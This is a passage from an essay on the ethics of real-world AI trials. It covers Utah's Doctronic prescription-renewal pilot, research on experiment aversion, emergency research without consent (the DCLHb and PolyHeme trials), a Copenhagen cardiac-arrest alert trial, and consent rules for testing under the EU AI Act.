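Uncertainty alone therefore cannot determine who needs an ethics board. The premise about learning narrows the argument by excluding ordinary product launches, whose purpose is to sell. The argument still covers real-world trials, which are by definition run to learn something.

Patients' exposure to risk can vary within a single trial. If Doctronic's software had made recommendations that nobody acted on, while patients' own doctors handled the renewals, it would have added almost no medical risk. Phase one comes close to this because physicians review the software's decisions in advance. The argument is strongest once the software acts alone.

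A company might deny that its deployment is meant to produce knowledge and say that it wants to sell renewals, with data as a by-product. Under the Belmont standard, however, research need only be part of the purpose, and an exemption makes the company's denial hard to sustain because the authority lifted the rule partly to get evidence from the trial. The authority cannot consistently cite learning as a reason to remove a protection and also deny that the people who lost it are research subjects.

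The last premise needs a reason why a wish to learn should create extra duties. A doctor who is only treating a patient has one aim. A researcher also wants to learn, and the two aims can conflict, since a new safeguard may slow recruitment or make the results harder to interpret. In Utah's memorandum, the Office considered leaving Doctronic without any health-records condition, and listed among the advantages that this "maximizes data collection on the unaltered pilot design". The Office chose a different option, but it had weighed data collection against a safeguard for patients. Independent review exists to handle such conflicts. Other protections may depend on the study. For example, van de Poel cites the argument that informed consent is neither necessary nor sufficient even for clinical research.

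### The objection that protections punish learning

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two untested appointment systems. It may install either one for all its patients without asking anybody. If it gives each system to half of them and compares the results, every patient faces a risk that the hospital could have imposed anyway, and later patients get the better system. A rule that requires ethical review only for the comparison doesn't protect patients from the untested systems, and it gives the hospital a reason to install one for everyone without finding out whether it works.

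Public agencies seem tempted to roll out programmes widely without studying them first. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian agencies reported that it was easier to launch a large-scale programme with uncertain effects than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports sixteen studies involving 5,873 people. The studies tested whether people judge an experiment comparing two policies more harshly than adopting either one untested. Each respondent read about a decision-maker who gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or ran an experiment that randomly assigned people to A or B. The respondent then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

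In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. On average, they rated printing the precautions on badges 3.93 and displaying them on posters 4.35, but rated an experiment comparing the two only 2.74. The researchers found similar gaps in six of seven other domains, including the design of autonomous vehicles, and among healthcare professionals. In the four experiments whose written comments they analysed, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy made this complaint, although their story didn't mention consent either.

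Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that such gaps can appear even if nobody dislikes experiments. If 30 per cent of diners cannot eat dairy and a different 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts, 60 per cent will object to being randomly given either a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts. The autonomous vehicle results fit this explanation, because 28 per cent of respondents objected to the experiment, less than the sum of the 11.5 per cent who objected to one policy and the 19 per cent who objected to the other. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how each respondent would have rated their less-preferred policy, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they re-analysed. They thought the other two scenarios, about the safety reminders and blood pressure drugs, had flawed designs.

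Answering their objection required a study in which the same people rated all three options. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, ran one with 1,955 people. In four of five scenarios, respondents on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. The exception was autonomous vehicles, the scenario closest to AI, where the experiment scored 3.62 and the less-liked policy 3.31.

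Later results are mixed. *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues) surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 per cent rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6 to 35 per cent rated it above both. The survey found no significant aversion to trials of new Covid drugs and vaccines, perhaps because experts clearly did not yet know the answer. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reported seven replications with 5,200 people and concluded that the earlier findings did not extend to other wordings and countries. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the one exact replication had succeeded, and that the other six had changed too many details at once to show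 why the effect vanished.

Disapproval in a survey may also be a poor guide to what people would choose. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, only 39 per cent picked an experiment. In another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72 per cent chose the experiment, as did 67 per cent of a small sample of policy experts. However, the people making these choices had a stake in good data because they might later earn money by predicting the results, and the experiment would not be run on them.

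So it is unclear how common the aversion is, but the objection does not depend on that. If a comparison adds no risk, it seems odd to protect people only from the comparison. The remedy could equally be to protect them from risky untested policies too, which is roughly what van de Poel's framework implies.

The objection is weaker against trials that need an exemption. The hospital in the example could lawfully install either system for everyone, but Doctronic could not lawfully have renewed everyone's prescriptions without an exemption. Its pilot therefore exposes patients to a risk that the law would otherwise have protected them from. The objection is somewhat stronger if the legislature would have legalised AI renewals outright instead, because a supervised trial is better than legalising renewals without supervision.

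### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week, researchers altered the news feeds of 700,000 Facebook users to test whether seeing certain emotions leads people to express them. According to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, they randomly assigned users to see slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language or no change. The results appeared in a 2014 paper, and the public was outraged.

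The case is hard because all the premises apply, in that researchers exposed people to an uncertain outcome in order to learn from it, but the added risk was small. Facebook lifted no legal protection to run the test, and an unaltered feed can also be gloomy. Nautilus quotes the view that users saw "essentially the same thing that they were going to see anyway". *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Google run tens of thousands of experiments a year, so requiring full medical-style review for every such test would also be a large undertaking.

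However, most of those experiments compare options that a company could defend giving to everyone. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the notorious cases, including Facebook's, involved policies that were objectionable even outside an experiment. Few users would accept a decision to make everybody's feed gloomier. The researchers also set out to measure the possible harm itself, and their sample was large enough for rare reactions to matter. If one user in 10,000 was vulnerable to a gloomier feed, the sample contained about 70 such people.

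Facebook therefore owed its users an independent review that could have excluded people at risk, and an explanation afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends such an explanation when telling people in advance would distort the result. Whether Facebook also needed users' consent in advance is more debatable at this level of risk.

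### Equipoise and the risks of each procedure

Medical ethics limits the risk of a trial mainly by requiring *equipoise*, real uncertainty among experts about which of the options being compared is better. Without it, researchers would knowingly give some patients inferior care. But if each doctor had to be personally undecided, few trials would finish, because doctors form hunches after a handful of cases. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that the uncertainty has to exist in the profession as a whole. A doctor who prefers one treatment may still enrol patients if informed colleagues disagree.

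Researchers can check for this disagreement by asking experts. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes a survey of 75 clinicians in Pakistan on whether they preferred usual treatment alone or with a talking therapy for young people who self-harm. Utah could poll doctors and pharmacists the same way before each group of drugs leaves advance review. Disclosing disagreement may deter patients. In *Study design factors influencing patients’ willingness to participate in clinical research*, they were less willing to join a study when its description mentioned that experts were uncertain.

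A trial usually includes procedures that do not treat anyone, and equipoise cannot justify those. In *component analysis*, an approach the bioethicist Charles Weijer helped develop, a committee reviews the risks of each procedure separately. Suppose a cancer trial compares two drugs and also takes an extra tissue sample purely for research. The drugs must be in equipoise with each other. The researchers must make the sampling as safe as they can and justify any remaining risk by the knowledge it yields, not by the promise of the drugs.

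In Utah, the decision to renew a drug is treatment, so the committee would ask whether experts are uncertain that the software makes this decision as well as the alternative. Recording why a patient declined to share health records serves research, and its main risk is to privacy. The memorandum does not separate these risks when it argues that the remaining risks to patients are "likely to be outweighed by the value of the data". The value of data can justify the risks of collecting it, but not a worse decision about a patient's blood thinner, which has to be defensible as care for that patient.

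### Compared with what?

Equipoise requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison can determine whether equipoise exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes five harmful mistakes in every 1,000 prescription renewals. Under ideal care, a doctor with the full medical record makes two. Under usual care, a busy clinic makes six. Without a renewal, 30 patients in 1,000 come to harm. The software is then more than twice as dangerous as ideal care, slightly safer than usual care, and far safer than no renewal.

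The Declaration of Helsinki generally requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. The Utah memorandum mostly compares Doctronic with ordinary care, which is a lower baseline. The Office considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health records, which can show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The pharmacy data Doctronic uses mainly shows what the patient collected. The Office accepted that the records would help but argued that much ordinary care is provided without them. Clinics often process renewals in a queue, with limited review of each patient. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never treated. Utah's pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

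These comparisons are partly persuasive, since it would be odd to forbid software to do what the state lets a hurried clinician do. But the Office had little evidence on how carefully clinics review renewals, and it conceded that precise national data are limited. It also said that the comparison with emergency departments and pharmacists is "not a complete defense". Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's patients have long-term conditions, and the Office wrote that changes over time matter most for these. An emergency refill is also meant to last only until the patient can reach a prescriber, whereas Doctronic's patients can regularly use it instead of asking one.

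After making these concessions, the Office still relied on the same comparisons in its recommendation. It rejected a strict rule requiring Doctronic to retrieve the patient's records or give the patient a free video appointment before renewing a drug. It preferred that the company recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines both.

Two of the Office's arguments are weak. It feared that the strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate it gave were 22.1 per cent of Utah's adults. But those people could have taken the free appointment, so the rule would have excluded mainly patients who refused one or could not attend. The Office also argued that records add little because the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum it proposed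 requiring current laboratory results for four drugs on that list, namely two blood thinners, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

Usual care is a reasonable starting point for comparison because it is what most patients would receive without the trial. But it is an average, and the Office does not know who chooses Doctronic or why. Doctronic's $4 chatbot may be worse for someone whose doctor reviews each renewal carefully, and much better for someone who is about to run out of tablets and has no doctor to call. Doctronic could ask every patient how they would have renewed the drug without it, and the Office could group patients by their answers and compare results within each group.

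The lowest baseline needs the most caution, because it makes almost any trial look generous. In the Tuskegee study, which began in the 1930s, American officials observed poor black men with syphilis without treating them. The men had little access to care, so researchers could tell themselves that they were taking nothing away. The study continued long after an effective treatment became generally available, and the Belmont Report records that researchers withheld it to avoid interrupting the project. A lack of care can justify offering people something unproven, but it does not justify withholding a safeguard that the organisers could easily provide, such as the free appointment in Utah.

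## Emergency research without consent

If existing care is bad enough, people may reasonably accept an unproven alternative. In some emergencies, American law even lets researchers give patients the alternative without asking them. Someone bleeding to death after a car crash cannot read a consent form, and treatment may have to start within minutes, before a relative can arrive. If researchers always had to ask first, nobody could properly test treatments for such patients.

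*Research Without Consent* (2003) describes a moratorium, beginning in the early 1990s, that essentially shut down resuscitation research for almost four years. It ended in November 1996, when a new FDA rule, 21 CFR 50.24, took effect. The rule allows a *consent waiver*, which is permission to study people without first obtaining their informed consent, in a narrow class of emergencies. The FDA later gave its reasons in *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011). Much standard emergency care had never been adequately tested because of ethical concerns about studying people who cannot consent. When researchers did run adequate trials, some standard treatments turned out to be useless or harmful. Patients outside research were still receiving untested treatments, and nobody was learning from the results.

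Researchers used the rule sparingly, in about two trials a year over its first two decades. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) puts the total enrolment at more than 45,000 people.

### The conditions for a waiver

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows an ethics review board to approve an emergency study without informed consent only if the board finds that the study meets all of the regulation's conditions. A licensed physician who is not otherwise involved in the trial must agree, and the FDA must authorise the study in writing.

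The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, but the trial need not measure deaths. A stroke trial may measure disability instead, because stroke patients are at risk of both.

The available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial must be necessary to find out whether the new one is safe and effective. According to the FDA, "unproven" covers standard care that nobody has rigorously tested. An effective treatment may still be "unsatisfactory", for example if few patients survive with it, it works too slowly, or it needs refrigeration that an ambulance lacks.

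The rule allows research without consent only when obtaining consent is not feasible, and three conditions must all be met. The patients' medical condition prevents them from consenting. Treatment has to start before researchers can get consent from a legally authorised representative, the person entitled to decide for the patient. Researchers also have no reasonable way to identify in advance who is likely to become eligible.

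Taking part must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal studies and other earlier evidence. The risks must be reasonable given the patient's condition and what standard care can do. The FDA therefore expects researchers to do the earliest safety and dosing studies on volunteers who can consent.

Finally, the study must be impracticable without the waiver. If a stroke drug works the same way in conscious and comatose patients, researchers should test it on conscious patients who consent. They should also seek consent in advance when this wouldn't cause undue delay, for instance from surgical patients at high risk of the emergency being studied. This may not work if the emergency is rare, because researchers would have to ask many people to find a few cases.

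### The protections that replace consent

The rule imposes several substitute safeguards. Researchers must commit to trying to reach the patient's representative while there is still time for the treatment to work and, if they succeed, asking for consent. If no representative is available, they must try to ask another family member whether he or she objects to the patient taking part. These steps help only patients whose representative or family can be reached in time.

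Researchers must tell the patient or family about the trial at the earliest feasible opportunity, and explain that they can withdraw without penalty. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* describes a pilot study of oestrogen for injured patients, in which the team notified 47 of the 50 patients or their representatives. Notification took six and a half days on average and 51 days at the longest.

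Other protections apply to the trial as a whole. Before the trial starts, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also publish their plans, including the risks and expected benefits, before it starts. Afterwards, they must publish the results and describe who took part. An independent data monitoring committee must oversee the trial throughout.

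### The DCLHb trial

The first trial under the rule showed the value of that committee. The FDA approved the trial three weeks after the rule took effect. Baxter Healthcare sponsored it to test DCLHb (diaspirin cross-linked haemoglobin), an oxygen-carrying fluid for people in shock from severe blood loss. Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues randomly assigned patients at American trauma centres to receive up to a litre of either DCLHb or saline, on top of standard care (*Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb) in the treatment of severe traumatic hemorrhagic shock*, 1999). Only six patients, or people acting for them, gave consent beforehand.

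Within 28 days, 24 of the 52 patients who received DCLHb (46 per cent) had died, compared with 8 of the 46 who received saline (17 per cent). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. A later analysis adjusted for any difference in how badly the two groups were injured to begin with, and still found that the DCLHb patients had 2.3 times the risk of death. Its abstract appears in Brown (2006), *Relevant Academic Literature, Applicable Federal Regulations for the Protection of Human Subjects*.

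*Monitoring a clinical trial conducted under the food and drug administration regulations* (Lewis, Berry and colleagues, 2001) describes how the trial ended. A review of fatal adverse events revealed the imbalance before the first planned interim analysis, and 24 days later the monitoring committee recommended that enrolment stop. The trial had enrolled 112 of a planned 850 patients. At full size, it would have given DCLHb to roughly 370 more people. If the gap had persisted, about 100 more of them would have died than if they had received saline.

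Asking for consent would probably not have prevented the deaths, because nobody knew that the fluid was dangerous. Consent lets people decide whether to take a risk that researchers can describe, but protecting patients from a risk that nobody foresaw requires someone to watch the results. An AI trial therefore needs independent monitoring even if every patient has consented.

### PolyHeme and the twelve hours in hospital

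A later trial of another blood substitute, PolyHeme, raised the question of when a waiver should end. The manufacturer, Northfield Laboratories, ran the trial at 29 urban trauma centres with 714 patients. Ambulance crews gave badly injured people with low blood pressure either PolyHeme or a salt solution. In hospital, the control group received blood as needed. The PolyHeme group continued to receive the substitute instead of blood, up to six units in the first twelve hours after injury.

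Few people objected to the ambulance stage, because ambulances did not carry blood and a salt solution cannot carry oxygen. The dispute was about the hospital stage. Three research ethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, wrote an open letter to review boards. Grassley (2006), then chairman of the US Senate's finance committee, sent the letter on to the FDA. The ethicists supported consent waivers in general and thought it worth comparing PolyHeme with blood. But they argued that the waiver should lapse as soon as suitable blood was available, and that after that only patients who had agreed should go without it. Hospital staff did try to obtain consent, but patients stayed in the trial by default if nobody had answered for them.

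Much of the dispute was about whether blood counted as an "unsatisfactory" treatment. *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (Stonecipher, 2007) cites a figure that blood is effective in about 75 per cent of cases. Blood also carries risks. The FDA had explained in 1998 that it would treat existing care as unproven or unsatisfactory wherever equipoise existed. On that reading, the hospital stage could qualify. Northfield argued that blood "may not be the optimal treatment for the early care of trauma", according to Medical Device Daily. The company also pointed out that its monitoring committee had reviewed data from the first 500 patients and recommended completing the trial.

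The ethicists had the better argument. Medical ethics already requires equipoise for every randomised trial, even when all patients consent. If "unsatisfactory" means no more than equipoise, the condition rules out no trial that ordinary ethics would allow. The monitoring committee reviewed deaths and adverse events, which doesn't answer the objection either, because it was about consent. The ethicists objected that an attempt to obtain consent was not enough, and that hospitals should not withhold blood from a patient unless somebody had consented.

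Within 30 days, 13.4 per cent of the PolyHeme group and 9.6 per cent of the control group had died, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial missed its goal of showing that PolyHeme was not materially worse, and the FDA refused approval in 2009, according to *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*. The long hospital stage was meant to imitate places where blood is unavailable. But *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier* notes that patients typically reached hospital in 26 minutes, so most of the time without blood was due to the trial's design.

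### Reasons for going ahead without asking

One defence of the waiver is presumed consent. Doctors treat unconscious patients without permission partly because they have a duty to save life and partly because they assume the patient would agree. Supporters of the waiver can extend this assumption to research, but someone who would want treatment might not want it chosen at random. In the surveys that Feldman and colleagues collected, 73 per cent of people approved of being enrolled themselves, about 16 per cent disapproved, and the rest were neutral or gave no answer. Presumed consent therefore matches what most people say they want, but it would enrol roughly one person in six against their wishes.

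The FDA recognised a limit on this defence when it explained the rule in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). The Indian Health Service had said that researchers might fail to get consent from a patient's family because the family has no telephone, or because it distrusts research and refuses. The Service thought a waiver could be fair in the first case but not in the second, because a waiver there would enrol people against their will in the communities with the most reason for distrust. The FDA agreed, and wrote that waiving consent where people would refuse if asked "would violate ethical principles".

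A second defence is that the trial may benefit the patient. This defence is strong when the alternative is almost certain death and weaker as the alternative improves. In the PolyHeme trial, a treated patient gave up salt solution in the ambulance for a fluid that might carry oxygen, but gave up blood once in hospital. Even in the ambulance the benefit was uncertain, and the DCLHb trial shows how badly a treatment with reasonable prospects can turn out. Half the patients in such a trial receive standard care instead of the new treatment, so enrolment offers each patient at most a chance of getting it.

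The trial may also help future patients, who will otherwise receive care that nobody has tested. Of about 90 comments on the proposed rule, 16 opposed it. Some of the objections recalled Cold War radiation experiments, which a presidential committee had condemned for using people as means to the ends of others. The rule partly meets this objection by requiring a trial to offer something to the patients in it, not only to future patients. PolyHeme's hospital stage was hard to reconcile with this requirement. Kipnis and his co-authors suspected that its design reflected the needs of wounded soldiers far from a field hospital, while the people forgoing blood were patients in American cities.

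None of these defences is sufficient alone. Consent can be presumed only if the trial offers a benefit that the patient would plausibly want. Appeals to the benefit to others must be combined with a limit on what researchers may do to patients. Together, the defences make a good case for a trial in which patients have little to lose and cannot give or refuse consent.

### What community consultation achieves

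Consultation is the rule's most distinctive protection and the one with the least clear purpose. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* notes that consultation does not replace consent or make an unethical study ethical. The FDA has not said what level of approval in a survey is enough for a trial to proceed.

Approval of research without consent depends heavily on the question asked. Feldman and colleagues collected surveys from 27 trials, covering 42,448 people. While 86.5 per cent would accept a trial in their community, only 58.4 per cent approved of research without consent in principle. Some surveys asked people whether they would "want to be enrolled", others whether they would "be okay with being included". Respondents also differed from the patients later enrolled. Men made up 43 per cent of respondents but 66 per cent of patients, and groups with more men were less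 willing to take part. The surveys also under-represented Black Americans.

Many people never hear about a trial. *Nonconsensual science* (Goodman, 2004) describes how staff at Loyola University's hospital system in Chicago tried to inform the public before the PolyHeme trial. They took more than 20 steps, including distributing information in schools and churches and holding two-hour meetings. Usually no more than five people came to a meeting, and sometimes nobody did. Some of those who came were enthusiastic investors in the company.

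People who objected to the PolyHeme trial could order a light-blue wristband reading "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". They had to know about the trial first and wear the band all the time in case they had an accident. Grassley (2006) complained to the FDA that the public had received no practical warning.

The best evidence on whether opt-outs work comes from people who had been through a trial. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, interviewed 93 patients and family representatives after a trial of giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, to injured people in air ambulances. None remembered hearing about the trial through the consultation, and none had known they could opt out. Eight said they would have opted out had they known.

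Yet 90 per cent of those interviewed were glad that they or their relative had been in the trial, and 88 per cent accepted the lack of consent in their own case. This is encouraging, but plasma had reduced deaths, and acceptance fell from 88 to 80 per cent when the interviewers asked people to imagine a neutral or bad result. Only 43 per cent agreed with assigning treatment at random, even after learning of the good result. The interviews also covered just 70 of the 169 patients enrolled at the Pittsburgh site. The bereaved were harder to reach, and seven people declined because the death was too painful to discuss.

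Agreement to stay in a trial is even weaker evidence. In the DCLHb trial, researchers asked for permission to keep 89 patients in the trial and obtained it for 87 (Sloan, Koenigsberg and Houghton, 1999, *The informed consent process and the use of the exception*). But the infusion lasted only an hour, so the risky part was over by the time most families answered.

Consultation can still change a trial. According to Grassley, researchers in Oregon suspended their part in the PolyHeme study after poorly attended meetings left them unable to get local approval. A recent example is a trial of two common sedatives, ketamine and etomidate, for patients who urgently needed a breathing tube. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff surveyed 789 people in hospital waiting rooms and held nine town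 halls and nine small discussion groups. About 92 per cent of those surveyed accepted the lack of consent or were indifferent to it. The organisers used the discussion groups' comments to rewrite patient documents and to train staff in how to approach families. The work cost about $19,000 per site, plus the coordinating centre's expenses.

So consultation mostly improves how researchers communicate, and it occasionally gives a review board grounds to stop them. It rarely gives an individual patient a real chance to refuse. PolyHeme's investigators gathered nearly 3,000 survey responses, but review boards and outside ethicists spotted the problem with the hospital stage. Consultation is a useful check on researchers, but it should not replace asking people directly when an organiser could do so.

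### Would AI trials qualify?

The rule covers only products that the FDA regulates, so most AI trials fall outside its legal scope. Its conditions are still a useful ethical test because they show the limits regulators set on exposing people to serious risk without their consent.

| Condition | Doctronic's renewals | Software reading booked scans alone | Delivery robots | Cardiac-arrest alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
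| Life-threatening situation | No | Seldom an immediate one | No | Yes, if the alert is right |
| Existing options unproven or unsatisfactory | Disputed | Disputed | No medical need to meet | Arguably, since dispatchers miss some cases |
| Consent not feasible | No, patients can answer | No, patients can answer | Hard to obtain, but pedestrians are able to consent | Yes |
| Prospect of direct benefit | Yes | Yes | Not for bystanders | Yes |
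| Impracticable without a waiver | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

Doctronic's trial fails the test most clearly on consent, because its patients are awake and typing answers to a chatbot that could also ask for their consent. They are also not in a life-threatening situation. Missed medication is a serious public health problem, and the company could reply that it kills many people each year, but the risk is spread over a large population and over months. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets usually has time to read a page about the trial.

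A patient with a booked appointment can decide beforehand whether to let software read the scan alone, even if the scan is for a deadly disease. A trial limited to unconscious patients who need urgent brain scans might qualify as emergency research without consent, because those patients cannot make that decision.

Delivery robots are a harder case because a company cannot ask every pedestrian for consent. But the rule waives consent only when a medical condition leaves the patient unable to give it. It also requires a benefit to the person at risk, and a pedestrian gains nothing from someone else's delivery. A robot trial therefore needs another justification, such as that it adds little to the ordinary risks of walking down a street.

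Rules for experimental blood substitutes are too strict for software trials with very little risk, but software that renews blood thinners without a doctor's approval poses more risk than that. Researchers who want to treat dying patients without consent must consult the community and publish their plans before they start, and an independent committee must watch the results. Utah's agreement required none of this. Doctronic's patients did choose to use the service, which matters a great deal, but they chose without learning that the state had agreed not to enforce a rule that protected them.

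### Detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls

One AI trial comes much closer to meeting the conditions. When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher who recognises it can coach the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. In Copenhagen, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested software that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, 2021). The software flagged 5,242 calls, and the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

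A person in cardiac arrest is dying and unconscious, and nobody can predict who will have one. The caller may be a stranger with no authority to consent, and explaining a study would use up the seconds that the software is meant to save. There was also a reasonable prospect of benefit, because in an earlier study of recorded calls the software had detected more arrests than dispatchers had. Testing on recordings serves much the same purpose here as animal studies do for a drug.

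Whether existing care was unsatisfactory is more debatable. Without alerts, dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of the confirmed arrests among the flagged calls, higher than the 75 per cent for blood. But the Copenhagen patients gave up no existing care, because the alert supplemented a trained dispatcher, who could ignore it, whereas PolyHeme replaced blood. A trial in which software answered the calls alone would take away care that usually works, and would face the same objection as PolyHeme's hospital stage.

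Only 654 of the flagged calls, about one in eight, turned out to be cardiac arrests. For the others, an alert might lead to unnecessary chest compressions or divert an ambulance from someone who needed it. A review board would have to count those risks too, even though the people who bear them do not meet the conditions for a waiver.

With the alerts, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of arrests, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The software had done well on recordings but made no clear difference when dispatchers had to act on its advice. An emergency service that bought the system without a trial might never have found this out.

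The same reasoning could extend to software that decides which patients an emergency department should see first. The FDA has confirmed that tests for diagnosing a life-threatening condition can qualify for a waiver of consent, since treatment may depend on the diagnosis. But the waiver would cover only patients who are in danger and unable to consent, not someone with a sprained wrist whom staff could still ask.

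## Consent in AI trials and the claim that asking would spoil the test

Emergency dispatchers cannot ask for consent to an AI trial while someone is in cardiac arrest. In most AI trials the organisers could ask, but some prefer not to because people who know about a test may behave differently or stay away. European law generally requires consent for trials of certain AI systems, but exempts police tests that could not take place if consent had to be sought.

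### What the AI Act requires outside a sandbox

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act cover real-world trials of *high-risk* systems, the Act's category for uses such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. The articles apply when a company runs its own trial, outside a regulatory sandbox, before the system goes on sale.

The company writes a testing plan that sets out the trial's aims, methods, location, population, length and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A trial can therefore begin without the authority having reviewed the plan. Article 60 keeps any ethical review that other laws require but does not add one.

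The company must also register the trial in an EU database. Trials for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. A trial may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six without fresh approval if it notifies the authority and explains why.

Each person must give informed consent before taking part. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 61*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists what the company has to explain:

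- the nature and aims of the test, and any "possible inconvenience"
- the conditions of the test and how long the person will take part
- the right to refuse, or to leave at any time without giving a reason
- how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the trial's registration number and a contact for questions

The company must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. This is much better than Utah's disclosures, which do not tell patients that the state has lifted a rule. But the list does not mention risk. Untested software might wrongly reject someone for a job, which is more than an inconvenience, and American research rules would require investigators to tell that person about the risk.

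People who withdraw must suffer no detriment, and they can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Withdrawal does not undo what the company has already done, but a separate condition partly addresses this by requiring that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For example, an employer can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, but a pharmacy can cancel a wrongly renewed prescription only until the patient takes the tablets. Read strictly, the condition rules out testing software whose decisions become irreversible before anyone can step in.

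### Sandboxes and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act is less clear about what people are owed when a trial takes place inside a sandbox. The title of Article 61 limits it to testing "outside AI regulatory sandboxes", and the Act's definition of real-world testing refers to the conditions of either the sandbox article or Article 60. Yet Article 76 requires authorities to check that tests inside a sandbox comply with Article 60, which contains the consent requirement. Genicot and Moraes (2025) concluded in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* that the most coherent reading applies Articles 60 and 61 in both settings, and called on the European Commission to clarify the point.

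Article 76 supports their reading, because it lists the conditions that an authority may waive inside a sandbox, and consent is not among them. The authority may waive the time limit and even the condition that the company appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The Commission adopted detailed sandbox rules in November 2026, and their recital on real-world testing, reprinted in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), does not mention consent.

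The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the range of systems that companies may test in real-world trials. Article 60 of the AI Act originally covered only the Act's list of sensitive uses. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, though separate laws on testing those products still apply. A new Article 60a lets member states allow trials of AI in cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and machinery. A state must first adopt a framework for these trials and notify the Commission before using it.

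Article 60a carries over the consent requirement but leaves out registration and reversibility. Omitting reversibility is understandable, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake too late. Omitting registration is harder to justify, because people who share a road with an experimental vehicle have good reason to look it up. The new article is stricter in one respect, since the company and the authority must agree on the plan, and silence does not count as approval.

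| | Outside a sandbox (Article 60) | Inside a sandbox | Vehicles, aircraft and machinery (Article 60a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | By the authority, or by 30 days' silence | Plan agreed with the authority | Plan agreed with the authority |
| Consent | Required, except in some police tests | Apparently the same | Required, with the same exception |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six | The authority may waive it | Six months, plus six |
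| Protection of vulnerable people | Required | The authority may waive it | Required |
| Registration | Required | Apparently required | Not carried over |
| Reversible outputs | Required | Apparently required | Not carried over |

The wider testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

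Until the later dates arrive, this timetable gives companies a reason to skip the trial. A company that launches recruitment software in early 2027 will not yet face the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but if it tests the software first under Article 60, it must ask every applicant for consent.

### The exception for police tests

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets an organiser test without consent "in the case of law enforcement", if seeking consent would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may have "any negative effect" on the people tested, and the organiser must delete their personal data afterwards. *Recital 141*, part of the Act's official explanation, presents this as the only exception to consent. Article 60 does not lift the Act's separate ban on most police use of live facial recognition in public places.

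The reasoning behind the exception seems to be this:

1. The test would produce valuable knowledge.
2. Asking people for consent would make it impossible to get that knowledge.
3. The test does not harm the people tested.
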